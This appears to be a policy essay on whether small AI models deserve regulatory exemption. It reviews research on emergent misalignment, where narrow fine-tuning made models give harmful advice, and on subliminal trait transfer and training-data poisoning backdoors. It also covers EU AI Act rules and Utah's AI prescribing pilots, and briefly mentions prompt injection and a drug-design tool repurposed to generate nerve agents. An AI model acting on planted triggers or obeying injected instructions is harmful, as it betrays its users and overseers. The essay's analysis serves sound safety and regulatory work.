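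This works because the network has few possible inputs. A low parameter count is little help when the input is text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses Pythia-160M, a language model with only 160 million parameters but a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. That allows about 1.3 × 10^14 three-token prompts, which would take four years to check at a million a second. There are about 10^47 ten-token prompts. A drafter who wants an easy route to exemption for very simple networks should therefore define them by the number of inputs they can receive, or by what someone has proved about them, rather than by parameter count.

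### Narrow training that causes broad harm

Developers often adapt a small model to a job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They expect its behaviour to change on that job and stay much the same elsewhere. In emergent misalignment, however, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to write insecure code. When asked about other things, the model told users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a way to make quick money.

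Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Their training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used their method to judge results. The researchers ask the model eight harmless questions and collect 50 answers to each. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

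The result at 0.5 billion parameters shows that small size does not prevent emergent misalignment. Finding out whether small models are less prone to it requires giving models of different sizes the same training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, using eight openly available models and 13 training sets. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers tested each model with up to 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out prompts on the same subject as the training set to avoid counting behaviour that the training had directly taught.

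They measured each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, the shift is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model behaves badly every time after fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the 13 training sets.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift | Shift in deception |
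|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | 0.446 |

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it changed. The rank correlation between parameter count and average shift is about −0.12, where 0 means no relationship. The four smallest models changed more on average than the four largest (0.31 against 0.15), but two unusual results account for much of that gap. Ministral-3-14B also lost ability during fine-tuning, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method could reach only part of its unusual architecture. The other six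 models show no trend. The researchers ran each combination of model and training set only once, so a repeat might change the order.

For 12 of the 13 training sets, the researchers also fine-tuned the same models on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones, and the shift was close to zero. Fine-tuning a small model on sound examples therefore does not seem to cause broad harm. But it is difficult to know that the examples are sound, because other researchers have produced the effect with data that looks innocent, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences. A developer that screens its data only for obviously harmful text could miss such a set.

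A developer could also miss the effect when testing the finished model. Averaged over the eight models, training on the insecure-code set produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test. An applicant could therefore honestly report a rate of zero for a model that had changed for the worse.

### How robust emergent misalignment is

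Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but doubt that it is as robust as earlier work implied. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and the second round of harmful advice had little effect. But they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they made the lengths similar, harmful advice could misalign the realigned model again.

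Their result casts more doubt on the fix for bad behaviour than on the existence of that behaviour. An applicant who finds bad behaviour and seems to remove it with a few good examples may only have taught the model to write longer answers.

A second dispute is whether the effect is surprising at all. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that someone with access to the original model can forecast where the harm will appear before any fine-tuning. They recorded the model's internal activity as a list of numbers for each prompt in a training set, then averaged the lists. They then measured how far the activity for each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more harmful answers to test prompts that lay closer to the average. Over 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation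 between distance and harm was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

Researchers have rarely forecast harmful behaviour rather than just wrong answers, so this result is encouraging for the idea of an exemption. But the correlation of −0.73 applies to averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and single answers are harder to forecast. When the researchers added a few random tokens to the end of a prompt, the harmfulness of the answers changed by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, and distance predicted almost none of the change. A more elaborate measure, which they fitted to the fine-tuned models' earlier answers, did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

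Li and colleagues worked with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. Their forecasts depended on access to the training data and to the model's internal activity, which may be available for a large model but not for a small one. They also found that changing the format of the training examples without changing their content, for instance from requests for advice to pieces of code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

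The third contribution, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026), argues that the harm spreads because a model learns to behave badly in general more easily than on one subject only. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues had to add a training penalty for departing from the original model to get a model that gave bad advice on only one subject. If this argument is right, a developer should expect bad data on one subject to have broad effects unless it takes steps to prevent them.

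The evidence now supports a more modest claim than the first reports made, but it still counts against presuming that small models are predictable. Training a small model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it broadly harmful, and none of the researchers in these disputes has found that being small protects a model. How far the harm spreads depends on the content, format and length of the examples, and researchers with the right access can partly forecast it.

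### Traits and abilities inherited from another model

Developers train many small models by distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Subliminal learning shows that developers cannot always control what the student learns by reading those outputs first. In one of the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

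Cloud and colleagues found that this happened only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Their explanation is that two copies of a model store information in the same parameters, so adjusting the student's parameters to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. A model with a different starting point stores information differently, so the same adjustment doesn't have this side effect.

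Later experiments mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two unrelated model families, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. Tang and colleagues ran many more trials on small models and found some transfer between different ones. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When they differed in both starting parameters and training data order, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points.

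These figures are fairly reassuring about the common practice of training a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. Models of different sizes cannot share starting parameters, so the small model should inherit little through number lists. The figures are less reassuring about a form of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. There, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the teacher and student were the same model, and a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Even so, the smallest model, Pythia-160M, picked up little from any of the larger Pythia models. The risk is greater for a company that trains a small open model on the outputs of someone else's version of the same model.

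Researchers have also argued over whether subliminal learning is a side effect of one training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose rank determines in how many directions it can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. When Feng and colleagues repeated the work with the best learning rate for each rank, the effect grew steadily as the rank fell. On the same 25,800 number lists, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. With far more data, full training also transferred the preference, and Tang and colleagues found the same in Pythia-160M. The effect therefore occurs without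 LoRA, but LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune models cheaply, makes it much stronger.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which is more troubling for a regulator, is that the inherited preference often appeared only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the original system prompt but only 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. A tester who left out the system prompt would have seen almost nothing wrong, even though nobody had planted a trigger.

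Knowing a teacher model's traits is not enough to forecast its student's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and animals, and measured how the students' preferences changed. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait rose more in the student than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could push its student further towards green than towards emerald. The other traits that rose tended to be similar to the teacher's, so a forecaster could predict the general kind of trait but would often get the exact one wrong.

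Abilities can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model trained to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student model, which began as a copy of the original model, then learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. It became better at counting letters but stayed far below the teacher, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

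Letter counting is harmless, and the gain was partial. A small model is also still likely to be less able than a large one, so small size guards better against unexpected abilities than against other kinds of surprise. But size alone does not determine ability, as the gains from reinforcement learning show. A presumption that small models are predictable would have to take into account what has happened to the model since pretraining, so it would no longer be a simple rule about size.

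### Backdoors that need the same number of documents at any size

Attackers can create a backdoor by planting documents in the text that a developer collects for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that attackers need about the same number of documents regardless of how much training data a model has. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make models with little training data easier targets and very large models almost safe.

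The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The larger models were trained on up to 20 times more clean text. Anthropic reports that 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably at any size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

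The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise above 50 already indicated clear damage. With 250 documents, the rise was roughly 400 to 500 in the three larger models and about 240 in the smallest. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart, so small size gave no useful protection.

These experiments show what happens to a model after someone plants documents in its training data, but not how often anyone does so. The behaviour they tested was harmless, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more damaging behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. Further training on clean text also weakened the backdoors somewhat.

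The poisoning result provides one argument in favour of small models. If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a developer who collects less text is less likely to pick up enough of them. But this advantage comes from the amount of text, and developers often train small models on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter used in this experiment. A rule based on parameter count would not distinguish small models trained on little text from those trained on a lot.

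Small models may also recover less well from poisoned training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on text containing planted comments that favoured one of two rival entities. The researchers then trained the models to follow instructions, as developers normally do before release. Afterwards, about 40% of the planted preference remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

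Contamination can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger or target. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, when a fraction ε of the training text was corrupt. The results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Both C and a increased with model size. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as the corrupt fraction falls. Which of two models is damaged more therefore depends on how much of the text is corrupt, and this also changed during training, so these results can't support a presumption about size.

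### Whether ordinary models become less predictable as they grow

In all the experiments above, someone first interfered with a model or its data. Studies that compare models as their developers released them are closer to the drafter's question, and the best known at first seems to support the presumption that small models are predictable. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several families of language models released up to 2024. They measured whether models succeeded on questions that people find easy, how often models avoided answering, and whether rewording a question changed the result.

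Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But the larger models, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, were not fully reliable on any range of easy questions, and people did not reliably notice those errors. Where earlier models had often avoided a question, the later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer, though rewording a question affected them less.

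This was a real warning about how people rely on AI, but it only weakly supports presuming that small models are predictable. The larger models answered more questions correctly, and the small ones also made mistakes on easy questions. Some of the small models' apparent reliability came from failing or declining so often that nobody would have trusted them. The study also changed model size and training to follow instructions together, and it predates today's reasoning models.

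Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question: when a model fails, does it fail the same way each time? They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from consistently giving the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that comes from giving different answers on different attempts. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error due to variance:

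error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means every failure is consistent, and 1 means every failure is inconsistent. Consistent failures are much easier to forecast, because someone who has seen one knows what to expect next time.

The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its failures were. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent even though accuracy was similar, so the difficulty of long tasks was not the only reason.

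Size had a less consistent effect. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, and the researchers describe the rise as noisy. When they grouped science questions by reasoning length instead of difficulty, Qwen3 models of all sizes were almost equally incoherent.

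Even where incoherence rises with size, the larger model may be easier to forecast. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The error is then 1 − p, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance's share of the error. A small model that is right half the time has an error of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5. A large model that is right 90% of the time has an error of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its incoherence is 0.9 and it looks more erratic. But p(1 − p) is also the best Brier score that any forecaster can expect, and by that measure the large model is much more predictable, at 0.09 against 0.25.

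Hägele and colleagues used a more complex formula for their main results, and they note that a model can make fewer errors and still be more incoherent. Their work is therefore a good reason to worry about long tasks, but not to favour small models. The predictors based on demand scales don't support favouring small models either, since they did slightly better on two very large models than on the average one.

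### Neither a presumption nor a tie-breaker

A model's small size is not enough reason to presume that it is predictable. An ordinary small model that was developed with sound data and never tampered with may well be free of all the problems above, but that would be because of its data and history, which the regulator cannot infer from its parameter count.

Size doesn't work as a tie-breaker either, because even a weak tie-breaker has to favour the same side consistently, and size does not. Small models seem somewhat less likely to develop unexpected abilities, but they seem just as vulnerable to emergent misalignment and planted backdoors, and what they learn from bad data may be harder to remove. A regulator who decided close cases by size would be right about as often as one who chose at random.

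Low training compute is still some evidence about how severe a model's failures could be, because a less able model can usually do less damage. The applicant can use it when estimating the worst credible failure. The Claude models of 2026 show that this evidence is weakening, and it does not indicate whether anyone can forecast the failures.

Suppose a company wants an exemption for its complaint router, which runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The company fine-tuned the model on old complaints and on replies written by another company's version of the same base model. Under a presumption based on size, the regulator would ask nothing more. It should ask where the replies came from and what the other company trained its version to do. It should also ask for results from tests run before and after the fine-tuning, on subjects unrelated to complaints and with the router's usual system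 prompt in place.

The company might have a much better argument than the size of its model if the surrounding software accepts only the names of the five departments and discards everything else. The router then cannot give anyone dangerous advice, whatever it learned in training. It could still send a complaint to the wrong department, but there are far fewer possible failures to predict.

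## Limiting the exemption to a narrow task

The complaint router's software accepts only a few fixed answers from the model inside it, which limits what can go wrong more than any knowledge of the model could. This restriction is part of the router's operating domain, the stated set of inputs, users and conditions for which an applicant makes a claim about behaviour. If an exemption applies only inside that domain, the applicant has far less to predict, but the regulator needs to know what keeps the system within it.

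### Writing and enforcing the domain

A domain for the router might look like this:

| Part of the domain | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Complaints in English from the company's web form, up to 2,000 words | Length and language checks that run before the model |
| Outputs | One of five department names, or "pass to a person" | Software that discards anything else |
| Users | Customers submit complaints, and named staff change settings | Logins and access records |
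| Tools and onward actions | None | A server with no outside connection and no passwords to other systems |
| Anything outside the domain | Refuse, and pass the complaint to a person | A detector and a staffed queue |

Everything in the right-hand column is outside the model. An engineer can read and test a short program that compares an answer with six permitted phrases, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. If the rule exists only as an instruction to the model, such as "reply only with a department name", it works only if the model reliably follows it, which is what the applicant is trying to prove.

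The output list works only if the model can produce nothing outside it. If the developer lets the model add a 200-token explanation of its choice, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible outputs rises from six to about 10^940, and these can easily include dangerous advice. Developers can also enforce the list while the model is writing, by setting to zero the probability of every token that could not lead to a permitted answer. The model then always gives a permitted answer, even to a complaint that makes no sense, which is one reason to have "pass to a person" on the list.

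The applicant should list the consequences of the router's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. A department name on a screen is harmless, but if another program freezes the customer's account whenever the router outputs "fraud", the list should include frozen accounts.

Inputs are the hardest part to control, because no one can list every complaint that customers might write. Suppose that 10,000 complaints arrive in a week, 200 of them fall outside the domain, and the detector catches 95% of those 200. Ten still reach the model. The detector is itself a predictor, and it may miss more when conditions change. Refusing a complaint is also safe only if someone handles it in time. A report of a gas leak that sits in the queue all weekend is as dangerous as one sent to the wrong department.

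### A general model with one job

A developer can build the router in two ways. The first is to train a model only to route complaints. Such a model can be built to output just six numbers, one for each permitted answer, so no input will make it write a sentence. The second is to use a system prompt to instruct a general language model to route complaints.

An instruction to do only a narrow task is part of the model's input. It changes which answers are likely but doesn't change the parameters, so the model can still write code or explain chemistry. A customer filling in a complaint form might tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and such attacks, known as prompt injection, sometimes work. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, but it doesn't reliably remove abilities either. Experiments on emergent misalignment showed that narrow training can alter a model's behaviour on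 unrelated subjects.

The specialised model's architecture limits it to the listed outputs. Well-built software can limit a general model to the same outputs, but only while the software works and nobody removes it. The specialised model may still misroute more complaints than the general one, so it is not necessarily more predictable.

Either design could therefore earn an exemption for the system, but the router is no reason to release the general model's developer from its own duties. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to the model, and another company may be running that same model as an agent. The developer would have a better case if it offered the model only inside restricted systems and could show that nobody would steal the parameters, but protecting the model from theft is one of the duties it would be asking to drop.

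### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

Article 52 of the AI Act lets a provider argue that a whole model poses no systemic risk. The nearest exemption for systems with a narrow task is Article 6(3), which applies to the uses listed in Annex III. These include screening job applicants, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and grading students. Systems for these uses are normally high-risk, so their providers must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and meet accuracy standards.

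A listed system escapes that class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in a note on the Commission's draft guidelines. The provider must intend the system to do one of the following:

- Perform a narrow procedural task. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into predefined classes.
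- Improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment. A program might flag that a teacher has started marking more harshly than before.
- Prepare for an assessment that someone else will make, for instance by translating or indexing the files.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify under any of these conditions, because the Act always treats it as high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table could qualify for the exemption, but software that uses the table to score the applicants could not, even if someone could predict every mistake it makes.

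The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities on request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cut the information that the provider has to register but kept both registration and the written assessment. Its 47 recitals, the passages that explain its purpose, contain no mention of a change to the four conditions.

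The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people.

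The draft would stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class through disclaimers or a narrow description of their product, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, and would require them to describe each use of a system that has several. Addleshaw Goddard note that having a person involved does not by itself take a system out of Annex III, because the Act requires human oversight of all high-risk systems.

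The draft also addresses providers who might split one product into many small ones. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool as four programs, one each to extract, translate, sort and rank. Three of them look procedural. Cuatrecasas explain that the exemption does not apply to part of a larger system, including a system of agents, if the system's joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Freshfields add that a component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

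All four conditions depend on what the provider intends the system to do and on the risk of significant harm. The provider does not have to report an error rate or show that anyone can forecast the errors. A program that misfiles 30% of documents could qualify if someone always catches the mistakes before they matter. It is odd that a provider can leave the high-risk class without showing that its system behaves predictably, because the 2026 regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

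European legislators can write rules about behaviour. The same regulation bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. According to its recitals, the ban also covers systems with other purposes if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

The Commission may be able to add predictability as a condition in Article 6(3) without a new law. As adopted in 2024, Article 6(6) lets it add conditions by delegated act if it has concrete and reliable evidence of listed systems that pose no significant risk. The change must not lower the Act's overall level of protection. An applicant's test results could be part of that evidence, but they would have to cover harm as well as accuracy.

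### Wachter's objection and the case for a carve-out

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argued in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that lobbying had weakened the Act, leaving far-reaching exceptions and too much reliance on companies certifying themselves.

Under Article 6(3), a provider saves money if it concludes that its own system is exempt, and the people whom the system affects are unlikely to see the reasoning. The condition for preparatory tasks is especially easy to interpret too broadly. Suppose a program summarises a 40-page asylum file and omits one sentence about torture. An official still makes the decision, so the program's task looks preparatory, but the omission may have determined the outcome. A less careful provider could describe the program as a reading aid rather than admit that its summary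 materially influences the decision.

The case for the exemption is that Annex III covers whole areas of life, and much of the software used in them is trivial. Without an exemption, a program that finds duplicate job applications could carry the same duties as one that decides whom to interview. Small firms would bear much of the compliance cost, and inspectors would spend time on harmless systems. Registration gives inspectors a list of cases to choose from, and the Act lets them reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

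These are good reasons to exempt narrow tasks, but weaker reasons to let providers decide whether their own systems qualify. An inspector can challenge only what looks suspicious on paper, and a bad summary is hard to tell from a good one without reading the file. A drafter could keep self-assessment for systems whose worst permitted output is trivial, such as the duplicate finder, and require prior approval for the rest.

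### Eight acne treatments in Utah

Utah has gone further than the EU in tying relief to a list of outputs. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Anyone who practises medicine in Utah normally needs a licence, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a company temporary relief from such rules while the office studies the results.

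Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a medical history and scan their faces with an app. The AI then calculates a severity score and recommends one of eight topical treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. Patients who need a medicine that is not topical also go to a human doctor.

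Supervision loosens in three stages, which Nolla set out in a post quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
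3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third stage could not begin before 28 December.

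Nolla does not have to forecast the AI's choice for any particular patient. Let Y be the list of permitted outputs and D the set of patients whom the system accepts. Whatever the AI chooses, the harm to any patient is at most:

worst harm = max over x in D and y in Y of harm(x, y)

The limit does not depend on the model, so it holds even if the AI picks at random or someone has planted a backdoor in it. Suppose the AI disagrees with physicians on 5% of 500 patients, and nobody can predict which 25 they will be. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told reporters that the eight treatments can cause nothing worse than local irritation or dryness. If so, the 25 patients face sore skin and acne that takes longer to clear, and a regulator could accept that without predicting individual errors.

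The limit depends on D as well as on Y. Tazarotene, a common acne cream, is unsafe in pregnancy, so if it were on the list, the worst outcome would depend on whether the app reliably excluded pregnant patients. Patients supply their own histories, and some will get them wrong. The AI could also mistake another disease for acne. A mild cream would do little damage in that case, but the delay in finding the real disease might be harmful. To cover this, "no treatment" and "see a doctor" have to count as outputs, with their own worst cases.

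The 95% target is less demanding than it looks. If physicians would give nine patients in ten the same standard cream, a program that always prescribed it would agree with them 90% of the time. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A test of that size is more informative than one of 100 patients, provided its cases resemble those of the people who now use the app.

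The legal terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) are a useful model for a drafter. The agreement grants relief for 12 months and only for the services in Nolla's written proposal. All parties must approve any change to the proposal in writing. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. A company that wants to be exempt because its system is safe should be willing to accept that last term.

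Utah's earlier pilot has a much longer list. Since January, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A wrong choice among these drugs can do serious damage, so Doctronic relies mainly on restricting the inputs by requiring that a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug to that patient. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. But a drug that suited a patient last year may not suit them now, and such a long list doesn't limit the harm if the AI misses the change.

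Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises the Doctronic pilot in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), calling Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Sunil writes that Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. This objection is strong against a list of 191 drugs but weaker against eight creams, since doctors need years of training largely because they may prescribe almost anything.

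Nolla's list may grow, however. Fadul hopes to include patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections, and the company is exploring birth control. The regulator has to work out the worst case again for each addition, and a good record with acne creams will be of little help.

### Aguirre's three properties

Unlike Article 6(3) and the Utah agreement, which both start from a particular use, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) starts from the properties of the system in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. He wants governments to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence while allowing AI that remains a tool.

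He sorts systems by three properties, which the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, defines. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He considers systems strong in only one of these the least problematic, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. He says systems strong in two are riskier and need "major efforts to manage", and that nobody should build one that is fully strong in all three.

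Aguirre's categories are a sensible way to think about losing control of AI. To escape human control, a system has to act on its own, cope with many kinds of obstacle and do so competently, and it will struggle if it lacks any of the three. An operating domain reduces autonomy by barring tools and onward actions, and reduces generality by closing the output list, but these reductions apply to the system, not to the model inside it. A drafter who used Aguirre's categories would have to say whether they apply to the system or the model, and would also need a cut-off for each property, which is harder to agree on than a single compute figure.

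The categories work less well for misuse. A model that designs proteins is highly capable, but it works on one subject and does nothing until a scientist gives it a task, so it is strong in only one property. Narrow tools of this kind can still be very dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing a program for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX.

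Aguirre does not claim that narrow tools are safe. Keep the Future Human compares a tool to a chainsaw and contrasts it with a pet tiger, and it counts AlphaGo among the least problematic systems partly because it is "very controllable". His defenders could add that his scheme is meant to prevent loss of control, and that other laws can deal with misuse. That is fair, but it means that narrowness justifies relief only from duties concerned with loss of control, and the EU's systemic-risk duties also cover misuse.

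Executive Order 14110, since revoked, treated narrow biological models more strictly than general ones. Developers had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequence data if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

An operating domain is little help with a protein-design model, because the model's possible outputs are too many to list. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 200 has 20^200 possible sequences, or about 10^260. No one can check them all for toxins. The laboratory that runs the model may be able to forecast very well how many of its designs will work, but that forecast doesn't show whether a particular design is toxic. The regulator could insist on accredited users and screen every sequence, and probably should, but the tool would then be closely regulated rather than exempt.

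A detergent company could still use the same model in an exempt system. Suppose its staff choose 50 variants of a stain-removing enzyme, test all of them for safety, and use the model only to rank them by how well they will survive hot water. The software accepts only an ordering of those 50. The worst the model can do is rank a poor enzyme first, which the company will discover when it washes something with that enzyme.

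## Measuring calibration and stability under changed conditions

A short list of permitted outputs limits the damage a wrong answer can do, but the operator still has to know which answers are likely to be wrong. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which staff can use to decide which answers to act on and which to check. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The scores also have to stay calibrated when the users, the wording or the surroundings change.

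### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by their stated confidence. In each bin she compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. She then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the complaint router handles 1,000 test complaints:

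| Complaints | Stated confidence | Routed correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 94% | 0.01 |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 0.10 |
| 200 | 60% | 55% | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.045

The stated confidence is off by 4.5 percentage points on average, and two-thirds of that comes from the middle bin.

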